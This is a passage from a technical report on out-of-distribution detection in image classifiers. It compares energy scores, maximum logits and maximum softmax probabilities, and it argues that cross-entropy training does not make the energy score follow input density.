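# Energy scores from classifier logits as proxies for input density

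## Classifier outputs, unfamiliar inputs and the energy score

In machine learning, a classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, usually with no class for "none of these". A network that has learned to tell cats, dogs and trucks apart will also label an X-ray as one of the three, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that supplied the training data (in-distribution) or, like the X-ray, from a different one. It overlaps with anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes how these fields developed largely apart.

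The energy score is widely used for this task. It combines a classifier's raw outputs into a single number that is higher for inputs resembling the training data, and it requires no change to the classifier. The researchers who proposed it argued on theoretical grounds that it is preferable to the classifier's own confidence because, unlike confidence, it follows the probability density of the inputs. A detector can work well even if the theory behind it is wrong, so this argument needs to be tested separately from the detector.

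### From logits to a single number

For an input x, a neural classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

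Suppose a photograph yields a logit of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71, so the class probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, so the probability alone means little. But MSP can still be useful for detection, because real digits tended to score even higher than noise and a detector only needs to rank inputs.

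The energy score starts from the sum that softmax uses as a divisor. The free energy of an input is minus the logarithm of that sum, and the energy score is the free energy with its sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}, \qquad S(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

For the photograph, log 64.71 is 4.17, so the free energy is −4.17 and the energy score is 4.17, a little above the largest logit. A second input has logits that are each 3 lower than the photograph's.

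| | Logits | Sum of exponentials | MSP | Free energy E(x) | Energy score S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4, 2, 1 | 64.71 | 0.844 | −4.17 | 4.17 |
| Second input | 1, −1, −2 | 3.22 | 0.844 | −1.17 | 1.17 |

The class probabilities are identical, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score drops by exactly 3. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on images of plant disease, explains that softmax removes the absolute size of the logits, while the free energy preserves it. This algebraic difference does not show that the absolute size carries information about familiarity, and some of it plainly does not. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained classifier can give some classes systematically larger logits whatever the evidence in a particular input, and its method subtracts each class's average logit before computing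 the energy.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the detector, compares the two scores on a pair of real images. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The MSP was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. A single pair chosen as an illustration doesn't show how the scores differ on average, but it does show the method's aim, which is to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when their MSPs are nearly equal.

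Liu and colleagues' general formula also contains a temperature T, which divides the logits before the exponential and multiplies the logarithm afterwards. They tried values from 1 to 1000, found that larger values made the two kinds of input harder to tell apart, and recommended T = 1.

Papers differ on the sign of the energy score. In this report, it means S(x) = −E(x), so a higher value means a more familiar input. *Catalyst* (2026) also uses this form, but *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* uses E(x) itself, so a higher value means a less familiar input. Weather forecasters use the same name for an unrelated measure of forecast quality. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026), the energy score of a set of forecasts is their average distance from the observed outcome minus half their average distance from one another.

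### Thresholds and how to measure a detector

To turn a score into a detector, practitioners choose a threshold, accept inputs that score at or above it, and flag the rest as OOD. Because they don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs the detector will encounter, they usually set the threshold using only in-distribution data, at a level that accepts a high share of those inputs.

Take 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 OOD inputs with these invented energy scores:

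| | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 3.1, 5.2, 5.8, 6.0, 6.3, 6.5, 6.9, 7.1, 7.4, 7.6, 7.9, 8.2, 8.4, 8.7, 9.0, 9.3, 9.6, 10.1, 10.8, 11.5 |
| OOD | 2.0, 2.8, 4.4, 5.5, 7.0 |

A threshold of 5.2 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those with scores of 5.5 and 7.0. The share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold is the FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives), which is 40% here and should be as low as possible.

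The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. All 20 in-distribution scores exceed the OOD scores of 2.0 and 2.8, 19 exceed 4.4, 18 exceed 5.5 and 13 exceed 7.0. So 90 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 90%. A score unrelated to where the inputs came from would get 50%. The digit classifier was confident on Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images, but the MSP still had an AUROC of 90%.

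A method can beat another on FPR95 but do worse on AUROC, because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC depends on the whole ranking. If the OOD input at 7.0 had scored 12 instead, the FPR95 would stay at 40%, since the detector already accepted that input, but the AUROC would fall to 77%.

FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, as above. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, the detector has to catch all five OOD inputs to reach 95%, so it flags everything up to 7.0. That includes 7 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, which makes FPR95 35% instead of 40%. The AUROC is the same under either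 convention, provided the score changes sign along with the label.

The difficulty of detecting unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on what they are. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put the object photographs of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that resemblance is hard to judge, so they sorted its test collections by how well existing detectors did on them, with the harder collections in the near group. The finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction.

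### Densities, and energies that define them

A probability density p(x) measures how concentrated a distribution's probability is near the point x. Integrating it over a region gives the probability that an input falls in that region, and the integral over the whole space is 1. The density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For a classifier of photographs, x is the full list of pixel values, and the relevant density is that of the distribution the training images were drawn from.

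Zhang and colleagues define the problem of OOD detection in terms of density. One distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. Their definition uses the joint density of input and label, so a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. This suggests a detector that estimates p(x) and flags inputs where it is low. But Salehi and colleagues note that some models built to estimate densities give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones, so even a score that follows an estimated density is not necessarily reliable.

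An energy-based model reaches a density by an indirect route. It begins with a function E(x), the energy, which gives every point a number, low where data should be common and high where they should be rare. Exponentiating minus the energy makes everything positive, and dividing by the total makes the result integrate to 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

Z is the normalising constant, or partition function. If x is a single number and E(x) = x²/2, then $e^{-E(x)}$ is 1 at x = 0 and 0.135 at x = 2. The area under this curve is Z = 2.507, and dividing by it gives a bell curve with densities of 0.399 and 0.054 at the two points. Raising the energy by 5 everywhere would divide $e^{-E(x)}$ and Z by the same factor, so the density would stay the same, but raising it by different amounts at different points would change the density.

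Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Z is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For example, log p(0) − log p(2) = E(2) − E(0) = 2. This is useful because, for images, Z is an integral over every possible arrangement of pixel values, and for most energy functions nobody can compute it or even estimate it reliably.

### Where the score came from, and the claim behind it

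Energy-based models go back at least to the Boltzmann machines of the 1980s, which have an energy defined for the whole network. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) gathered the later work in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*. They describe energy as a measure of how badly an input X and a possible answer Y fit together, and prediction as finding the answer with the lowest energy. To get probabilities, they exponentiate the negative energies and normalise over the possible answers to one fixed input. For a classifier, these answers are the classes. Their free energy is minus the logarithm of the normaliser. They stressed that energies come in arbitrary units. They also discussed detection by threshold, using faces as the example, and said that the system must be trained to give higher energies to images that look less like a face.

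The step from classes to inputs came with Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They took each logit as minus the energy of an input and a class together, which defines a joint density:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_y p(x, y) = \frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z}$$

Here Z runs over all inputs as well as all classes. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so this reading doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Adding the same number to every logit of one input doesn't change its class probabilities either, but under this reading it changes the density at that input. Fitting the class probabilities alone therefore doesn't determine the density, so Grathwohl and colleagues trained their networks, called joint energy-based models (JEM), to fit p(x) as well. The extra training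 was slow, and runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to classifiers trained only to classify, without the density training. On CIFAR-10, the score let through markedly fewer OOD inputs than the MSP did. Detection work has relied on it ever since, and *Catalyst* adopts it partly because it is so prevalent. In the version published at NeurIPS, Liu and colleagues wrote the density as above, took logarithms, observed that log Z is the same for every input, and concluded that the energy is "linearly aligned" with the log-likelihood. They argued that the MSP is not, because its logarithm also contains the largest logit, which varies from input to input. A later revision replaces this derivation with an argument based on how training lowers the energy of in-distribution data, but its conclusion still calls the scores "provably aligned" with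 the density of inputs.

The claim to be tested is that S(x) follows log p(x) better than the MSP does, where p(x) is the density of the training distribution. In the strict form of the claim, S(x) equals log p(x) plus a constant, so ranking inputs by energy score is the same as ranking them by density. In the looser form, S(x) only has to correlate with log p(x) more closely than the MSP does. The equation in the NeurIPS version holds by definition for the density that the logits define, but the claim holds only if that density matches p(x).

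Two of the paper's reviewers raised related questions (NeurIPS, 2020). One noted that the log p(x) of a joint energy-based model is the same energy score shifted by a constant, and that Grathwohl and colleagues had found it a much worse detector than the same network's MSP. The reviewer asked why the score should do so much better in a network not trained to model density. The second reviewer asked whether a score aligned with the density would fail where density models were already known to fail.

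## How energy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability are related

The energy score, the MSP and a third common score, the maximum logit, are all computed from the same K logits. The maximum logit is the largest of these, with no normalisation. One line of algebra relates the three scores. Liu and colleagues used it to argue that the MSP is biased and unsuitable for detection, but the algebra supports that conclusion less well than it seems to.

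### An identity and two bounds

Write m(x) for the maximum logit. The MSP is $e^{m(x)}$ divided by the sum whose logarithm is the energy score, so log MSP(x) = m(x) − S(x), which rearranges to

$$S(x) = m(x) - \log \mathrm{MSP}(x)$$

For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the maximum logit is 4 and −log 0.844 is 0.17. They add up to the energy score of 4.17.

With two or more classes the MSP is always below 1, and it cannot fall below 1/K, its value when all K logits are equal. The term −log MSP(x) therefore lies between 0 and log K:

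$$m(x) < S(x) \le m(x) + \log K$$

The width of this band is 2.3 for 10 classes, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1000. For this reason, *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. The approximation is closer when the classifier is more confident. The two differ by 0.11 at an MSP of 0.9 and by 2.3 at an MSP of 0.1.

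A classifier that is confident about nearly everything should therefore give almost the same results with the maximum logit as with the energy score. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six collections of OOD images. The average FPR95 was 48.23% for the maximum logit and 48.25% for the energy score, and the AUROCs were 89.90% and 90.00%. The MSP had a similar AUROC, 89.83%, but its FPR95 was 37.17%, so it must have ranked the inputs differently.

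The energy score and the maximum logit don't always agree this well. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (Jung, Dipnall and colleagues, 2024) compared them on CLIP, which classifies an image by measuring how well it matches a text description of each class. After tuning on 16 images per class, the average AUROC over 13 datasets was 85.09% for the maximum logit and 84.60% for energy. But on a dataset of aircraft types, the maximum logit scored 64.57% and energy scored 71.61%.

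The identity has the odd consequence that, among inputs with the same maximum logit, those with less confident predictions have higher energy scores. If the photograph's logits were 4, 3.9 and 3.9 instead of 4, 2 and 1, the MSP would drop from 0.84 to 0.36, but the energy score would rise from 4.17 to 5.03.

The energy score can be more reliable than the MSP when a familiar image resembles two classes, such as a photograph of a dog that looks much like a cat but nothing like a truck. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, show a CIFAR-10 image of a dog whose logit for dog is only slightly above its logit for cat. When two logits tie for first place and the rest are far below, the MSP is about 0.5, which suggests an unfamiliar input even though the image is familiar. The energy score is about 0.69 above the maximum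 logit, so the tie does not lower it.

But an input that weakly resembles every class gets the same bonus. Suppose a classifier with 1000 classes gives one input a logit of 12 for one class and 0 for the other 999, and gives a second input a logit of 10 for one class and 5 for the others. The first input has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 12.01. The second has an MSP of only 0.13 but a slightly higher energy score, 12.05, because the exponentials of its 999 smaller logits add up to more than the exponential of its largest logit.

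### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN images

The identity also gives the maximum logits, up to rounding, of the two images that Liu and colleagues used as an illustration.

| | Energy score | MSP | −log MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image (in-distribution) | 11.19 | 1.0 | about 0 | about 11.19 |
| SVHN image (OOD) | 7.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.10 |

The energy scores differ by 4.08 and the maximum logits by 4.09. All of the separation therefore comes from the maximum logit, and the other nine classes reduce it by about 0.01. The pair illustrates the maximum logit equally well, and nobody derives that score from the density of the inputs.

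The general argument in the same paper has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues wrote the identity as log MSP(x) = E(x) + m(x). For in-distribution inputs, the free energy E(x) tends to be lower and the maximum logit m(x) higher, so the two terms partly cancel. They concluded that the MSP is a biased score and unsuitable for detection. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to predict how well a pre-trained network will transfer to a new task, repeats the argument.

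But the energy score, S(x) = m(x) − log MSP(x), also combines two terms with opposing effects. For in-distribution inputs, m(x) tends to be higher and −log MSP(x) tends to be lower, because the classifier is usually more confident about them. If partial cancellation disqualified the MSP, it would disqualify the energy score too. The usefulness of either score depends on how well the remainder separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, which only measurements on trained networks can settle.

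### Inputs that the three scores rank differently

Three invented inputs to a three-class classifier are enough to make each score pick a different favourite.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0, 0 | **0.99** | 5.0 | 5.01 |
| B | 6, 4, 4 | 0.79 | **6.0** | 6.24 |
| C | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 0.33 | 5.5 | **6.60** |

MSP ranks A as the most familiar input, followed by B and then C. The energy score reverses this order, putting C first even though the classifier gives every class the same probability. The maximum logit ranks B first, then C, then A.

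The scores disagree because they treat the logits below the maximum differently. Raising one of these logits raises the energy score, lowers the MSP and leaves the maximum logit unchanged. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe this as a difference of sign, with the smaller logits making an input look more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under the MSP. The better sign varies by network, and each score had the lowest FPR95 on one of the three ImageNet classifiers in their comparison.

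A small increase in one logit raises the energy score by that increase multiplied by the probability of the class. If the top class has a probability of 0.99, the energy score responds almost entirely to changes in the maximum logit. If 1000 classes are equally likely, each logit has a weight of 0.001, and the energy score responds to small changes as an average of the logits would.

### Temperature

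With the temperature T included, the energy score is

$$S_T(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Guarrera and colleagues note that the same bounds hold with T log K in place of log K. As T approaches 0, the bounds converge and the score approaches the maximum logit.

At high temperatures every $f_k(x)/T$ is close to 0, so the exponentials are close to $1 + f_k(x)/T + f_k(x)^2/2T^2$. Adding them up, taking the logarithm and multiplying by T gives

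$$S_T(x) \approx T \log K + \bar f(x) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{2T}$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of the input's K logits and Var(x) is their variance around that mean. The first term is the same for every input, so it has no effect on the ranking. The variance term fades as 1/T, which leaves the mean logit. The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a mean logit of 2.33, and its score moves from the maximum to the mean as T rises:

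| T | $S_T$ | $S_T$ − T log 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 13.40 | 2.41 |
| 1000 | 1100.95 | 2.33 |

Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 got worse when they raised T from 1 to 1000, and they attributed this to more uniform predictions. The expansion suggests, more specifically, that at T = 1000 the detector ranks inputs almost entirely by their mean logit.

There is some evidence that the mean logit is a poor signal. Liang, Hou and colleagues compared CLIP's sorted logits on familiar ImageNet classes and on OOD photographs of plants and animals. The familiar images had higher maximum logits but lower logits for the other classes, and the means were often similar. They didn't examine Liu and colleagues' network, so this explanation of the temperature result is likely but untested. The class probabilities also don't determine the mean logit.

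Whether a temperature is high depends on how spread out the logits are. Suppose one input's logits have a mean 0.1 higher than another's but a variance 10 lower. At T = 10, the variance term contributes a difference of 0.5 and determines the ranking, but at T = 1000 it contributes only 0.005, so the mean determines the ranking. CLIP's logits are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so T = 1 is already a high temperature unless they are first multiplied by a large constant.

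Liu and colleagues tried these temperatures because raising the temperature was known to improve detection with the MSP. In an earlier detector called ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant divided the logits by T before applying the softmax. Detection improved as T rose, but only slightly beyond about 100. ODIN also changes each image slightly to raise its MSP. Together, the two steps reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet.

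The same kind of expansion explains why raising the temperature T has opposite effects on the two scores. At high temperatures, the ranking by MSP depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which raises the score, and the average squared gap, which lowers it. The effect of the squared gap fades as T grows. Liang, Li and Srikant found that in-distribution images tended to have larger values of both, so raising T removes a term that hurt detection. This leaves the average gap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues later used as a score called LogitGap.

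At temperature T the identity becomes $S_T(x) = m(x) - T \log \mathrm{MSP}_T(x)$, where $\mathrm{MSP}_T$ is the MSP computed at that temperature. For large T, the second term, $-T \log \mathrm{MSP}_T(x)$, is approximately $T \log K$ minus the gap between the maximum and mean logits. Adding $m(x)$ cancels the maximum logit, so the energy score reduces to the mean logit plus the constant $T \log K$, while $\mathrm{MSP}_T$ still depends on the gap.

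But T = 1 isn't the best choice for every network. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a classifier trained partly on OOD images. Its OOD inputs were concentrated at low energy scores, and the paper reports that a large T widened the gap between them and the in-distribution inputs. This is compatible with the expansion, because the mean logit will separate outliers well if training on them lowers all of their logits together.

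### When two scores make the same detector

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95, and the same false positive rate at any other true positive rate, so they are interchangeable for OOD detection even if their values are very different.

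If one score is a strictly increasing function of another, both order every pair of inputs the same way, including ties, so they have the same AUROC, which depends only on that order. Conversely, suppose two scores have the same AUROC for every choice of in-distribution and OOD distribution. If the in-distribution always produces the input x and the OOD distribution always produces y, the AUROC is 100% when x scores higher, 50% when they tie and 0% when y scores higher. The two scores must therefore order x and y the same way. Since this holds for every pair of inputs, each score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

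The MSP and its logarithm are therefore the same detector, and so are the energy score and the energy score plus any constant.

The theorem also weakens an argument that Liu and colleagues based on histograms of the scores. The MSPs piled up near 1 while the energy scores were smoothly spread, and they took the smoother spread as a sign that energy separates inputs better. But one can spread out the MSPs without changing any AUROC or FPR95, for instance by replacing each one with its log odds, log(MSP / (1 − MSP)). An MSP of 0.99 becomes 4.60 and one of 0.9999 becomes 9.21. The MSP already ranks the CIFAR-10 image and the SVHN image in the right order, and if the CIFAR-10 image's published value of 1.0 was really 0.9999, its log odds would exceed the SVHN image's by 4.6, a bigger gap than the one between their energy scores.

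With two classes and logits (a, −a), all three scores are equivalent. The maximum logit is |a|, and the others are

$$\mathrm{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|a|}}, \qquad S = |a| + \log\left(1 + e^{-2|a|}\right)$$

The MSP and the energy score both increase strictly with |a|. At a = 0 the MSP is 0.5 and the energy score is 0.69, at a = 1 they are 0.88 and 1.13, and at a = 3 they are 0.998 and 3.002. For this classifier, the two scores therefore rank inputs identically and perform equally well as detectors. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, because the mean logit is always 0 and so the variance term decides the order, however small it becomes.

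Writing the same classifier with logits (2a, 0) instead of the symmetric form gives identical class probabilities, but the energy score becomes log(1 + e^{2a}), which rises with a rather than |a|. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the second class then get the lowest energy scores.

With three classes, fixing the mean logit at 0 is no longer enough for one of the three scores to determine the other two, because two numbers can still vary independently. These are roughly the size of the largest logit and the gap between the other two.

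| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, −1.1, −1.1 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 2.27 |
| 2.1, 1.9, −4.0 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 2.70 |
| 2.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 0.91 | 2.0 | 2.09 |

The maximum logit ranks these inputs in the order shown. The second input has another class with a logit close to its maximum, so the MSP ranks it lowest and the energy score ranks it highest.

If two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, neither can be the better detector for all data. For example, if every in-distribution input had the logits of input A above (5, 0, 0) and every OOD input had those of input C (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), the MSP would have an AUROC of 100% and the energy score 0%. Swapping the two distributions would reverse the results. An argument that the energy score is better in general therefore has to rely on some fact about trained networks or the inputs they receive, such as the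 proposed link to the density p(x).

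## Why cross-entropy training does not make the score a density

Liu and colleagues reach their density formula by reading each logit as a negative energy. They start from the Gibbs distribution, the exponentiate-and-normalise formula of energy-based models, applied to the classes of a single input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\sum_k e^{-E(x,k)}}$$

The Gibbs distribution over classes is the softmax formula with $-E(x,y)$ in place of the logit, so "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" sets $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$. Normalising over inputs instead of classes then gives $\log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$, where $S(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$ is the energy score and $Z$ is the normalising constant. The paper uses this equation to claim that the energy score follows the density and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't.

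The derivation goes wrong when it sets $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$. Softmax fits the Gibbs formula equally well with $E(x,y) = -f_y(x) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any function of the input, because the factor $e^{c(x)}$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. Setting $c(x)$ to zero therefore doesn't change the class probabilities. But choices of $c(x)$ that differ by more than a constant give different densities after normalising over inputs, and the derivation does not determine which one matches the training data.

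Later papers often cite the conclusion as settled. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, chose the energy score partly because it is "provably aligned with the density of inputs". *FEVER-OOD* (2024) treats the free energy as an unnormalised p(x) that lacks only the partition function. *CATCHFed* (2025), on training with few labels across many devices, describes the score as a measure of how closely an input matches the training distribution. *ETran* repeats the equation for log p(x) and then replaces the logits with the network's internal features. The formula gives an "energy" for any list of numbers, so computing one does not show that it follows the density of anything.

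### What the loss determines

The standard loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. In terms of the logits it is

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = S(x) - f_y(x)$$

The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 has an energy score of 4.17, so if its label is cat, its loss is 4.17 − 4 = 0.17. If every logit is 3 lower, the energy score falls to 1.17, but the loss is still 1.17 − 1 = 0.17. In general, adding c(x) to all of an input's logits changes both the energy score S(x) and the label's logit $f_y(x)$ by c(x), so the loss, which is their difference, stays the same. The loss therefore constrains only the differences between an input's logits, not their overall level.

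The energy score splits exactly into these two parts. Since $\log p(k \mid x) = f_k(x) - S(x)$ for each class k, averaging over the K classes and rearranging gives

$$S(x) = \bar f(x) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x)$$

The whole offset is in the mean logit $\bar f(x)$, and the other term depends only on the class probabilities. For the photograph, the mean logit is 2.33 and the other term is 1.84. Cross-entropy training fits the class probabilities. Any information in the energy score that is not in the class probabilities must be in the mean logit, which the loss does not constrain.

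Even with more data, training would not determine the energy score S(x). A classifier that gives the exact class probabilities at every input has the lowest possible expected loss. Adding the same function of x to all its logits leaves those probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but adds that function to the energy score. Adding −2S(x), for example, changes the score to −S(x), which reverses the ranking of every pair of inputs. More generally, adding h(x) − S(x) changes the score to any chosen function h(x). Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, prove a version of this result by adding the logarithm of an arbitrary positive function to the logits, and conclude that the energy score need not reflect the density.

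An ordinary network can produce many such offsets without extra layers. Its last layer usually computes the logit for class k as $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the class's weights and bias. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weight vector adds $v \cdot h(x)$ to every logit. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged for every input, but it can change how the energy score ranks inputs.

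The offset also weakens the case against the MSP. The logarithm of the MSP is m(x) − S(x), and c(x) raises both terms equally, so it cancels. Liu and colleagues argue that the MSP is biased because it subtracts the energy score from the maximum logit, but this subtraction makes the MSP independent of c(x), which training leaves undetermined. They are right that the MSP doesn't follow the density, but their argument gives no reason to expect the energy score to follow it either.

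Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) encountered the offset as a practical problem in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*. In networks that classify the nodes of a graph, they attribute extreme energy scores to "logit shift", and these extreme scores spoil detection when a detector averages scores over neighbouring nodes. Part of their remedy is to penalise the variance of the logit sum across nodes. If the penalty reduced this variance to zero, every node would have the same mean logit, and the energy score would depend only on the class probabilities. The penalty therefore suppresses the part of the score that was supposed to carry extra information about density.

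### What a training step does to the score

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for class k is p(k | x), minus 1 if k is the correct class. For the photograph labelled cat, the components are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, which add up to zero. *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper proposing a different loss for classifiers, notes that this sum is always zero and attributes it to competition between the outputs. A small gradient-descent step on the logits themselves therefore raises the correct one and lowers the others by the same total amount, so the mean logit doesn't change.

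The second derivatives of the loss don't constrain the overall level of the logits either. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains a weaker and a stronger model together by mixing their logits, shows that multiplying the matrix of second derivatives by a vector of ones gives zero. This means the loss has no curvature in the direction that shifts all logits equally. The paper uses this to explain how the level can drift during training without affecting the loss.

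A lower cross-entropy loss doesn't by itself imply a lower free energy on familiar data. Written in energies, the loss is E(x, y) − E(x), so the free energy E(x) has a minus sign. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue, in the later revision of their paper, that training lowers the free energy because it raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum of exponentials. Salehi and colleagues repeat this argument in their survey. Yang and colleagues repeat the claim from a formula that omits the correct class from the sum, which hides the minus sign.

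The effect of one small step can be calculated. If each logit moves against its gradient by a small step size η, the energy score changes by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \left( p(y \mid x) - \sum_k p(k \mid x)^2 \right)$$

For the photograph, the sum of squared probabilities is 0.727. The score rises by 0.844 − 0.727 = 0.117 times the step size if the label is cat, and falls by 0.685 times the step size if the label is truck. The sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability, so to this approximation the score never falls when the classifier ranks the correct class first. The claim is thus roughly right for correctly classified training data but can fail badly for the rest.

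Even where the score rises, the mean logit stays fixed in this calculation, so the entire rise comes from more confident class probabilities. Real training changes weights that all inputs share, so the mean logit can move as a side effect, and a step that raises the score of a training photograph may also raise the score of an X-ray. Even if training lowers the free energy of familiar inputs, it may lower that of unfamiliar inputs just as much.

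A density has to integrate to 1, so it can't rise in one place without falling in another. Cross-entropy imposes no such trade-off between inputs, because it normalises only over the classes of each input. The logits give the log of the joint density, up to a constant, only if their offset from it is the same for every input. Softmax doesn't enforce this, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves its output unchanged. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, write out this offset and say that in standard training p(x) is "not being optimized at all".

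Grathwohl and colleagues had already described the level of the logits as an "extra degree of freedom" and gave it a training signal of its own. They split the objective into log p(y | x), which they trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and log p(x), whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial \theta} - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\left[ \frac{\partial S(x')}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

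Here θ are the network's weights and x′ are inputs drawn from the density the network currently defines. Following this gradient raises the score on training images and lowers it on the model's own samples. To produce those samples, Grathwohl and colleagues started from random images or earlier samples and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the energy score, adding a little noise each time. Cross-entropy has no equivalent of the second term, which lowers the score on the model's samples.

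Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the true density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier would if its task were to separate the training distribution from uniform random noise, rather than, say, cats from dogs. They also see this equivalence as a reason to doubt density itself as a detector, since a network that learns to separate photographs from noise may learn little about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

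### Two Gaussians and one classifier

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a counterexample in which everything is computable. The data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The classes are equally common and have the same covariance, which describes the spread. In the simplest version x is a single number, one class has mean 2, the other has mean −2, and both have variance 1. The density is

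$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \left( e^{-(x-2)^2/2} + e^{-(x+2)^2/2} \right)$$

A classifier with the logits −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2 gives the correct class probabilities. Its energy score is the logarithm of the bracketed sum, so S(x) = log p(x) + log(2√(2π)) ≈ log p(x) + 1.612. The strict form of the density claim is therefore true for this classifier.

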